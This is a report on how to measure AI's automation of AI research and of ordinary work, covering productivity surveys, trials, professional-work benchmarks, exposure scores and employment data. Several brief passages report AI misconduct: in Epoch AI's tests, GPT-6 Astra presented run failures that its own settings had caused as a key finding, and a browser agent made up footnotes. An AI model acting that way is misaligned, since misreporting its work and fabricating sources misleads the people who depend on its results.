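Companies often skip this calculation and ask staff how much AI helps them. In one Anthropic survey, employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work and thought it made them 50% more productive, though most said they could fully delegate no more than 20%. In a later poll, conducted in March 2026, 130 people from Anthropic's research teams reported a median uplift of fourfold. Anthropic found a large gain plausible but thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

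METR's 2025 trial is the main reason to doubt people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source software they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

The developers used much weaker models than those of 2026, so the 19% is little evidence of current productivity. Their mistaken belief is more relevant, because better models don't necessarily make people better at judging how long a task would have taken without them. METR cited this difficulty when it reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, along with the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

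Surveys and trials can also disagree when everyone is right, because they measure different things. Anthropic's earlier survey found that 27% of the work people did with Claude was work they wouldn't otherwise have done. Suppose an engineer used to finish ten tasks in a five-day week. With AI the ten tasks take four days, and the engineer spends the fifth day on 15 small improvements, each worth a tenth of a normal task:

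- A count of finished tasks has gone from 10 to 25, so output is 2.5 times as high.
- A trial that timed only the original ten tasks would find the engineer 1.25 times as fast.
- The value of the week's work has gone from 10 to 11.5, or 1.15 times.

METR's 2026 survey found the same kind of gap between gains in speed and gains in value.

Trials have also become harder to run. In February 2026, METR changed the design of its study because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so a trial that left them out would understate the gain. Developers who run several agents at once also can't easily say how long any one task took.

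Wilmers and colleagues avoided some of these problems by following the same Anthropic employees over time. They found that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Such a study doesn't require anyone to give up AI, and better hiring can't explain the result. But employees may adopt a tool when they start a project that suits it, so the study doesn't isolate the tool's effect as a randomized trial would.

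### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even an accurate figure for researchers' productivity does not give the speed of research as a whole, which also depends on computing power. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if AI helped its staff about ten times as much as it did at the time. If staff were already four times as productive, as they reported, that would mean a gain of about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this far too high and guesses that progress would double if everyone worked about five times as fast. It puts the equivalent figure in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at around eight times.

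These estimates imply very different effects of labour on progress. If progress is proportional to labour raised to a fixed power, that power is 0.43 when doubling progress takes five times the labour, 0.33 when it takes eight times and 0.19 when it takes forty times. The same fourfold gain would then make progress 1.8, 1.6 or 1.3 times as fast. People who trust the staff survey could therefore still disagree about whether AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress or raised it by less than a third.

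METR avoided this conversion by estimating the pace of progress directly. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic applies to "well specified tasks". METR also found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

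The companies have since begun to publish another measure of pace, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training (lower is better). In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5. In December, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

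A company can't easily improve these curves by training a model for particular benchmarks. However, they leave out the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. If AI mostly speeds up that stage, the curves won't show it. Loss also falls when a company uses more chips, so outsiders would need to know how much computing power went into each point to tell how much the algorithms had improved.

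### The figures still missing

Cunningham and colleagues list three things that outsiders most need to know: how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how research spending divides between staff, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, and how many technical advances come from AI. Algorithmic improvement is hard to measure mainly because estimates of the computing used in training have been uncertain since 2024. A count of AI's advances would be the most direct evidence of automation, but companies would have to agree on what counts as an advance and who deserves credit for it.

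The division of spending matters most for the growth models, because they need to know how fast total research effort is growing. Cunningham and colleagues calculate this by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending. What outsiders know about those inputs is patchy:

| Input | Existing estimates | What companies could add |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | Total staff grew two to three times a year; pay was about a third of the cost of developing models | Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority |
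| Computing for experiments | About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 | Spending over time and by type of research |
| Computing to run AI researchers | None found by mid-September 2026 | Spending over time and by type of research |

The gap in the last row could considerably change the estimated growth in research effort. Suppose that in one year staff grow 2.5 times, computing for experiments grows 3.3 times and computing for AI researchers grows 10 times. If AI researchers take 5% of spending, staff 30% and experiments 65%, research effort grows about 3.2 times. If AI researchers take 30%, staff 25% and experiments 45%, it grows about 4.3 times.

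If algorithms become three times as efficient in that year, the returns to research effort are 0.94 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point of capability would then have to produce a gain of about 16% in the first case and 20% in the second, instead of the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

Anthropic's September snapshot of its computing helps a little, but it leaves out wages and data, and a growth rate can't be calculated from a single snapshot. OpenAI's figures suggest that the missing share, spending on agents, may already be large. At customer prices, the median researcher's agent use of $600 a day comes to $150,000 over a year of 250 working days, and $7,000 a day for someone at the bottom of the top tenth comes to $1.75 million. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. If OpenAI published its total spending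 on agents at cost, along with its research payroll and its spending on experiments, outsiders could calculate most of the weights.

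## Measuring task automation across the economy

An AI company can look up how its own researchers use AI, but nobody has such records for a whole economy. Evaluators have to combine tests of professional work, surveys, usage data and payrolls, which often seem to disagree. For example, by April 2026, judges rated the best model's work at least as good as an experienced professional's in 85% of comparisons on one prominent test, yet US unemployment was 4.0% seven months later.

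### How the tests choose and judge work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. It starts with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP and takes the occupations in each sector with the largest total wages. It keeps an occupation only if at least 60% of its work is digital, based on GPT-4o's labels for the occupation's tasks in O\*NET.

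Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, modelled on their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. To score a model, other experts in the occupation compare its work with a professional's, both unlabelled, and say which is better. Each comparison takes over an hour, and two experts agree only 71% of the time. The experts may also have recognised some models by their style, such as the frequent dashes in OpenAI models' writing.

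GDPval selects occupations based on wages, but includes the same number of tasks for each. An occupation with a small payroll therefore counts as much in the overall score as one with a large payroll.

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects that people have already completed, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, though the median was 11.5 hours and $200. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

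The evaluators agreed 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. But nearly every AI project failed in the first round, and judges can easily agree about corrupt files and childish drawings. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves.

A third test, APEX-Agents, covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared all three:

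| | GDPval | RLI | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them | Finished freelance projects | Experts wrote them, then made them harder for AI |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Designs, video, audio, 3D models | Short text answers |
| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant ones too |
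| Judge | Human experts | Human evaluators | An AI with a list of correct facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing fields by their share of GDP, because AI's impact is very uneven and many tasks already don't justify the price of the best models. Their test covers 11 fields where they expect those models to matter most, including chip design, law and finance. This is sensible for comparing the best models, but a rising score would be weak evidence about ordinary work because they deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate.

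### Why the scores are so far apart

When GDPval came out in autumn 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported GDPval scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. In RLI's first results, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the record had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, set by Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5, which had scored 84.9% on GDPval, completed 6.3% of RLI projects.

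The length of the projects can't explain most of this gap. A 29-hour project is about as long as four GDPval tasks. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 85% chance of success on each of four parts, it would complete 0.85^4, or 52%, of the projects. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on RLI doesn't fall on projects that take humans longer. Models finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. METR's time horizon therefore doesn't work as a summary of models' ability on these projects.

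The kind of output probably matters more. Most RLI projects involve images, sound, video or 3D models, and AI agents are poor at checking such work. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom from a floor plan and photographs. It submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A project also has to be complete to count. In the first round, evaluators found 36% of the AI's submissions incomplete and 46% of poor quality, with some overlap.

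Both tests leave out most of the confusion of an ordinary job. The AI gets a complete brief and cannot ask the client questions. GDPval excludes work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or talking to colleagues. RLI excludes tutoring, project management and anything else that needs a team or regular contact with the client. Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores would mean workers shift from doing tasks to delegating and checking them, rather than whole professions being automated.

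Both pictures could be accurate for the same office. Suppose a worker spends an hour checking the AI's output on each task and redoes the task from scratch if the AI failed. With an 85% success rate, a seven-hour task takes an average of 1 + 0.15 × 7, or about two hours, which is 3.4 times as fast. With a 16% success rate, a 29-hour project takes an average of 1 + 0.84 × 29, or about 25 hours, which is only 1.1 times as fast.

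Some of the rise in RLI scores from 2.5% to 15.8% probably comes from better test conditions, which would mean that the early scores understated what AI could do. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project and, according to Brand and Burnham, one hour. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise their drafts. The usual budget was $50, but Claude Fable 5 had $150 because it costs more to run.

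Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge. After calibration on older models, the judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human evaluators scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An evaluator who relied on it would have noticed the improvement but overestimated it by a factor of two or three.

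### Newer tests and real tasks

GDPval scores are close to the maximum, and testers are switching to other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists no GDPval score. It reports 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test of professional work, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 18.1%. In September, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase to its main index. This test consists of projects that last several weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of files. Such tests are more realistic, but each time one replaces an older test, evaluators lose the trend they were following.

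Another approach is to give AI work that an organisation needs done. In February 2026, an Epoch AI researcher tried this with three tasks. Claude Code rebuilt the website for the GATE growth model, but with wrong results and missing features. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that, even after about forty comments from the researcher, had so many small errors that the researcher would rather have started again. ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article into a newsletter and made up the footnotes. The researcher put the chance of success by the end of 2026 at 5% for the article and 10% for each of the other tasks.

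*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks at Epoch AI in November, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The result comes from one small research organisation, and staff may be harsh judges of whether AI can do their own work. But other employers could repeat the exercise cheaply, and models are unlikely to have trained on a company's unpublished work.

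### Three ways to count the same progress

Even if everyone agreed on which tasks AI can do, they could disagree about how much work that is. Consider an economy with three jobs, made up of eight tasks:

| Job | Tasks and what a person earns for each |
|---|---|
| Answer a customer | Find the order ($5), write the reply ($5) |
| Prepare monthly accounts | Sort receipts ($20), match payments ($20), work out the tax ($160) |
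| Make a short advert | Write the script ($20), choose music ($20), edit the video ($150) |

Now compare three AI systems with different skills:

| What the system can do | Share of tasks | Share of pay | Share of jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort receipts, match payments, write scripts, choose music | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Work out the tax | 13% | 40% | 0% |
| Find orders and write replies | 25% | 2.5% | 33% |

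Each system ranks first on one measure. The share of tasks also depends on how finely the work is divided, since splitting "match payments" into three tasks would raise the first system's score without changing what it can do. The share of pay is closest to the quantity used in the growth models. The share completed is more useful to an employer who wants to know whether a job still requires a person.

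In the first Remote Labor Index (RLI) results, Grok 4 ranked ahead of GPT-5 by number of projects completed but behind it by value. Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects, or about five, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, or about four. GPT-5's projects were worth $1,180 and Grok 4's were worth $858, out of a possible $143,991. Every agent's share was lower by value than by number, which means the agents mostly completed cheap projects. With so few successes, a single expensive project could have changed the order.

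### What exposure scores measure

Testing AI on every occupation would be very expensive, so economists often use exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could affect. *GPTs Are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known scores. People and GPT-4 read descriptions of tasks and judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality of the work. In the version most studies use, a task counts fully if the model alone could save that much time, and half if it would need extra software. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which four count fully and four count half, its score is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.6.

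The score describes a possibility, regardless of whether anyone in the occupation uses AI, whether the law allows it or whether the software exists. It also doesn't distinguish a tool that helps a worker from one that replaces the worker.

The exposure score also doesn't account for customers buying more when a service gets cheaper, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) points out. Suppose AI halves the time needed to design a website. If lower prices double orders, designers work as many hours as before. If orders rise by only 20%, hours fall by 40% (1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6), though the exposure score is the same in both cases.

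### Who uses AI, and how

Usage data can show which tasks people actually use AI for. Anthropic's Economic Index records whether a Claude user delegates the whole task (automation) or works on it with the model (augmentation). The distinction is useful because the two kinds of use might have opposite effects on jobs. But the index covers only one company's customers, and a task that somebody delegates in a conversation may be a small part of a project that a person still runs.

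A Stanford lab compared the employment of workers aged 22 to 25 with how people use Claude in each occupation. Their employment had fallen or grown more slowly where people mostly delegate tasks to Claude, but had no clear relationship with the share of augmentation, in which people collaborate with it. This fits the idea that AI replaces beginners only when people delegate tasks to it, although employers may delegate most in occupations that were already shrinking.

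Surveys cover people and firms that don't use Claude. The lab collects five surveys and finds that the share of individuals who use AI has generally risen, though some recent surveys show a fall in use at work. In one of the five, Yotzov and colleagues (2026) asked firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how they use AI now and how they expect to use it in three years. Adoption is already widespread and is highest among US firms. Firms expect to use more of every kind of AI except text generation, perhaps because so many already use it.

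Adoption figures are a poor measure of how much work AI does. A firm where a few people use a chatbot to edit their emails may give the same survey answer as a firm that has handed its customer service over to AI. The forecasts that managers gave Yotzov and colleagues are more useful as a record of firms' plans than as predictions, because managers may know no better than anyone else what AI will be able to do in three years.

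### From use to output

The clearest evidence of the gap between AI use and output comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. At the upper estimate, each unit of coding led to less than half as many releases as before. Downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

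Programmers may be putting more into each release, or writing software for their own use that they never publish, and both would have some value. But the same pattern would also appear if testing, design and deciding what to build still take as long as before. Estimates of AI's economic effect based on coding activity would have been several times too high.

AI's contribution is even harder to find in the whole economy. The Stanford lab follows 12 US indicators that would change if AI were causing explosive growth. As of May 2026, seven of them, including growth in total factor productivity, showed no sign of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence.

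The strong evidence includes a rising share of income going to owners of capital instead of workers. This share would approach 100% in an economy that no longer needed human labour. But it had been rising long before the current AI boom, so a further rise is weak evidence that AI is responsible. One of the mild signals, the growing share of business equipment made up of computers and related equipment, has a similar problem because the share has only returned to its level in the early 2000s.

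### Jobs and pay

Payroll records make it possible to look for effects in particular groups of workers. The Stanford lab and ADP Research follow about 25,000 US firms, which employed 4.6 million people in the sample in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. By April 2026, employment had changed at these average yearly rates:

| Workers | Least exposed fifth of occupations | Most exposed fifth of occupations |
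|---|---|---|
| All ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |
| Aged 22 to 25 | +2.0% | −3.8% |

Over the whole period, that comes to a fall of about 12% for young workers in the most exposed occupations and a rise of about 7% for those in the least exposed. The number of young software developers and customer service workers fell, while the number of young home health aides grew. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the sample, so even a large change among them hardly affects the total.

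Whether AI caused this is disputed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), whose work the Stanford data extend, found that the pattern remained after they accounted for interest rates and remote work and left out technology firms. Other researchers, whom the lab reviews, reached different conclusions:

- Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that didn't.
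- Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it made no difference whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI.
- Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that exposure to remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring.
- The Budget Lab at Yale (2026) found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment.
- Johnston and Makridis (2026), using data up to 2024, found that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI.

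Some of these results are compatible, since a fall in employment among beginners may not show up in total employment. The Danish result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI is responsible, because firms that encourage AI use should then show a larger effect. It is not decisive, since employees often use AI without encouragement. The Stanford sample includes only firms that existed throughout the five years, so it misses any jobs created by new companies.

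Freelance work may react faster, because a client can stop ordering it at any time. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a paper by Siddiq and Zhang that followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%. Education, experience and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful and demand shifted towards cheaper workers. AI may therefore affect what expertise is worth before it eliminates many jobs.

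*Work at the Frontier*, a separate study of the same website by OpenAI and Upwork, found that projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both findings could be true if AI reduces demand for some services and raises it for others. Clients with ambitious projects may also be more likely to ask for AI, in which case AI didn't cause the larger budgets. Both companies have an interest in concluding that it did.

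Asking employers directly avoids some of these statistical problems but adds others. In an S&P Global survey, the share of businesses that had reduced their workforce because of AI was five percentage points larger than the share that had increased it. The expected gap for 2026 was two points. These figures count businesses, not jobs, so a firm that cuts three jobs offsets one that adds three thousand. Larger firms increasingly expected cuts, while small and medium-sized firms expected growth.

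Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The bank also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend. Subtracting one number from the other wouldn't give AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoff count leaves out people whom firms decided not to hire. Companies also choose which reason to give for layoffs, and blaming AI may sound better to investors than blaming poor sales.

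The national figures for November 2026 are also hard to interpret. HRD America (2026) reports that payrolls fell by 6,000 and hiring stalled, while unemployment was 4.0%. Weak hiring with few layoffs could mean that firms were using AI to avoid taking on new staff, or just that they were nervous about the economy.

### Physical work

Almost all these measures concern work done on a computer. GDPval and RLI exclude physical tasks, and exposure scores for language models are low for jobs such as home care. An AI could therefore score perfectly on both tests and still be unable to do physical work such as cleaning or roof repair.

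Tests for physical work are at an early stage. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75 on a preview of a robotics test, which measures how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. The testers were already adding harder tasks. A high score doesn't mean that any robot is cheap and reliable enough to do the job. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, robotics and self-driving vehicles had some of the largest gaps between firms' current use and the use they expect in three years, so robot orders and installations would be worth tracking.

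### Which measures move first

Scores on tests of ability should change first, possibly long before the economy does. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. OpenAI's models reached parity with professionals on GDPval around the end of 2025, and a year later the effects on total employment and productivity were still small. It is too early to know whether GDPval gave a warning well in advance or a false alarm. RLI is the better test to watch now, because its scores are still low and its projects are closer to work an employer would pay for.

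Waiting for AI to complete whole projects could still be too late for some workers. The 7% fall in exposed freelance work had happened by March 2026, when the best RLI score was about 4%. The two figures cover different mixes of work, but clients can use AI to do the easy parts of a project themselves and pay freelancers for less work, even if the AI can't complete the whole project.

Delegation of tasks to AI, demand for freelancers and the hiring of beginners probably change next. A firm can leave a vacancy unfilled without paying redundancy, reorganising a department or explaining the decision. Tracking these three indicators could give governments some warning of wider job losses, if the data separate occupations where people delegate tasks to AI from the rest. Layoffs and unemployment come later, and productivity gains appear in statistics later still, because firms often have to reorganise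 before a new technology raises their output.

Unlike other measures, spending on computers and robots comes before the machines do any work, but investors may be wrong.

This order is an informed guess, because no economy has yet gone through large-scale automation by AI. Recording predictions in advance is one way to check it. Mogensen and Stockton report that Cotra favours the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters for predictions about the next six months, year and five years. The questions cover benchmark scores and events such as companies reporting slower hiring because of AI. If forecasters predict the scores correctly but keep getting the hiring wrong, evaluators will learn that the scores are a poor guide to jobs.

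## Whether one test suite can serve both purposes

One test suite could give early warning of both kinds of automation if AI's ability to do AI research and its ability to do ordinary work rise together. Otherwise, evaluators have to choose one ability to test or pay for two suites.

### Evidence that abilities rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

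However, Epoch AI warns that correlations between tests are higher when the models come from different years, because new models outscore old ones on almost everything. Suppose three old and three new models take a research test and an office-work test. Every new model outscores every old one on both tests, but within each group, the models rank in opposite order on the two tests. The rank correlation across all six models is still 0.54.

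A correlation between rankings also does not measure the size of the gains. If research scores doubled with each new model while office scores rose by one point, the correlation would still be 1. High correlations are therefore good evidence that the same models tend to lead in both fields, but weak evidence that both abilities improve at the same pace.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this common ranking into a single score for each model. Epoch AI launched it with nearly 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing:

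expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) but about 35 more on WeirdML (α = 0.08).

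Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from a large table of scores. Models rate highly if they do well on hard benchmarks, and benchmarks rate as hard if strong models do badly on them. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This method can compare models that never took the same test, which is useful because, as Epoch AI notes, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

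But a single score can hide opposite strengths. For example, two research benchmarks and two office-work benchmarks could be equally noisy and have the same slope and a difficulty of 150. A model that scores 50% on all four would then have an Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of 150, and so would a model that scores 80% on the research benchmarks and 20% on the office ones. Such extreme cases seem rare among the benchmarks in use. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large common factor and a second that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on the second factor were good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics.

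*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, suggests using this method to detect a sudden acceleration caused by automated AI research. That would work if the acceleration were general. But if the abilities measured by a quarter of the benchmarks improved three times as fast as before and the rest kept their old pace, the average would rise only 1.5 times as fast. From the average alone, an evaluator couldn't distinguish this from a modest acceleration across all the benchmarks.

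Time horizons also don't show whether one test suite can serve both purposes. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and Epoch AI lists the time horizon among the measures whose correlations are probably inflated. Time horizons don't suit the Remote Labor Index, because its longer projects aren't harder for AI.

### Where abilities separate

Epoch AI also calculates versions of the index for particular fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, two points above Claude Fable 5.1, but 164 in software engineering, three points below Claude Fable 5.1. With the two slopes given above, a three-point difference changes a score near 50% by about 6 to 16 percentage points. That difference could affect which model a company chooses for research, but it is small compared with the 36 points between GPT-6 Astra and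 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

The gap is wider between tasks that a program can check and tasks that need human judgement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between the two. They note that most tests for AI improving itself use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and they plan to repeat open-ended tests as models improve.

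Epoch AI found a similar gap in its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for employees' work, but Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised their output on every task. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 put far too much information into a graphic it was asked to design in Epoch AI's style. The two models with the highest ECI scores were among those that fell short in Hong's November test.

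One of these mistakes came from research and the other from ordinary office work. The clearest division in the evidence is therefore between checkable and open-ended tasks, and both fields contain both kinds. A test suite for either field could give a false alarm if it contained only checkable tasks.

It is less certain that the gap is growing, because few people have repeated the same open-ended test over time. Models are improving at some of Epoch AI's tasks. For example, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

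### Judging research proposals

Choosing what to study is one of the hardest research skills to test, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale.

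The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With 92 pairs, guessing usually gives a score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was barely above chance. In November, Sarah Wang tested newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one below it. Over the same period, models kept improving on tests with checkable answers.

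These results are weaker evidence of poor judgement than they look. The human figure measures agreement, not whether the preferred proposal would have led to better research. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. They had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, to judge months of work.

Some of the models' errors also came from the way the test presented the proposals. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs that shared a question rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. The test covers safety research, so it is only indirect evidence of how well models can choose experiments aimed at making models more capable. Some of those choices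 are easier to check, since a company can run both experiments and compare the results.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues show how AI research could accelerate without the economy doing the same. In their model, only narrow capabilities help improve algorithms, while broad capabilities raise economic output.

Algorithmic progress accelerates on its own if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the speed of progress by more than 1%. This increase is the sum of the direct effect of better algorithms, with AI's help held constant, and the effect of the improved narrow capabilities. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, the sum must still be above 1% after adding a third term, the "superelasticity", which measures how the benefit that broad capabilities get from better algorithms changes as algorithms improve. It is negative if that benefit shrinks, for instance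 because good data on ordinary work are scarce.

Suppose the first two effects are 0.5 and 0.7, and the superelasticity is −0.3. The first two effects sum to 1.2 for algorithms, and adding the superelasticity gives 0.9 for broad capabilities. After algorithmic efficiency has doubled ten times, algorithms are improving four times as fast as at the start (2^(0.2 × 10)), while broad capabilities are improving half as fast (2^(−0.1 × 10)). These invented numbers show that algorithmic progress can speed up while progress in broad capabilities slows down, even when better algorithms help both.

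Evaluators could look for this by comparing progress on two suites, but not by comparing points. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues, ECI points resemble IQ points, in that modelling assumptions determine what each extra point means. Evaluators could instead choose levels with a practical meaning, such as completing a tenth of whole jobs, and forecast when models will reach them if past trends continue. Comparing the actual dates with the forecasts would then give these readings:

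| Research suite | Work suite | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Early on all tasks | On time or late | Narrow acceleration |
| Early on checkable tasks only | On time or late | A growth spurt that may stall |
| Early on all tasks | Early on all tasks | General acceleration |
| On time | Early | Developers have concentrated on commercial skills |

Cunningham and colleagues call the division between narrow and broad capabilities a strong simplification. They find it plausible that a narrow acceleration would extend to other easily checked work, including much of mathematics and coding, with real but very uneven economic effects. Progress could later spread to tasks that are harder to check.

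That spread could be abrupt. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a 2025 essay, argues that companies put constant effort into automating AI research, so progress there should be fairly steady. They have less reason to train models to teach or write fiction until AI research is automated, and could then automate such work quickly. If so, low scores on the work suite would reflect what companies had trained their models to do, not how soon the models could learn the rest. Evaluators could check this by giving a model a little training on a few unfamiliar occupations and measuring how much it improves.

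### A suite for AI research

An existing broad suite is unlikely to contain enough AI research tasks. GDPx, the test by Kan and colleagues, has 206 tasks across 11 fields, and only one of those fields is AI self-improvement. If the tasks were divided evenly and graded pass or fail, each field would have about 19, and a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. One organisation could run both suites, but each suite needs its own score and enough tasks to make that score useful.

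The tasks for a research suite could come from Epoch AI's list, with extra weight on those that still delay the rest. Checkable engineering tasks would measure whether AI is speeding up the work it already does, and open-ended projects would test whether it can choose a question, abandon a failing approach and recognise a flawed result. Evaluators should also record the cost of reaching a fixed score, since efficiency growth was the most informative input in Tadepalli's sensitivity analysis.

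To test judgement, evaluators need many more examples than TASTE has. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labelled them with reviewers' soundness scores. A yes-or-no test of that size would have a margin of error of about 3 points, compared with 10 for TASTE. But a sound proposal may not be worth pursuing, so a suite would need both kinds of test.

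The open-ended tasks should be hard enough that the best current models usually fail but make measurable progress. They should also be kept secret, because a model that has seen the published method doesn't have to invent one. Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to the test. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one benchmark with the test-maker's software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. Evaluators should therefore run the suite once with fixed software, to measure the trend, and once with the developer's best tools, to see what its researchers can do with the model.

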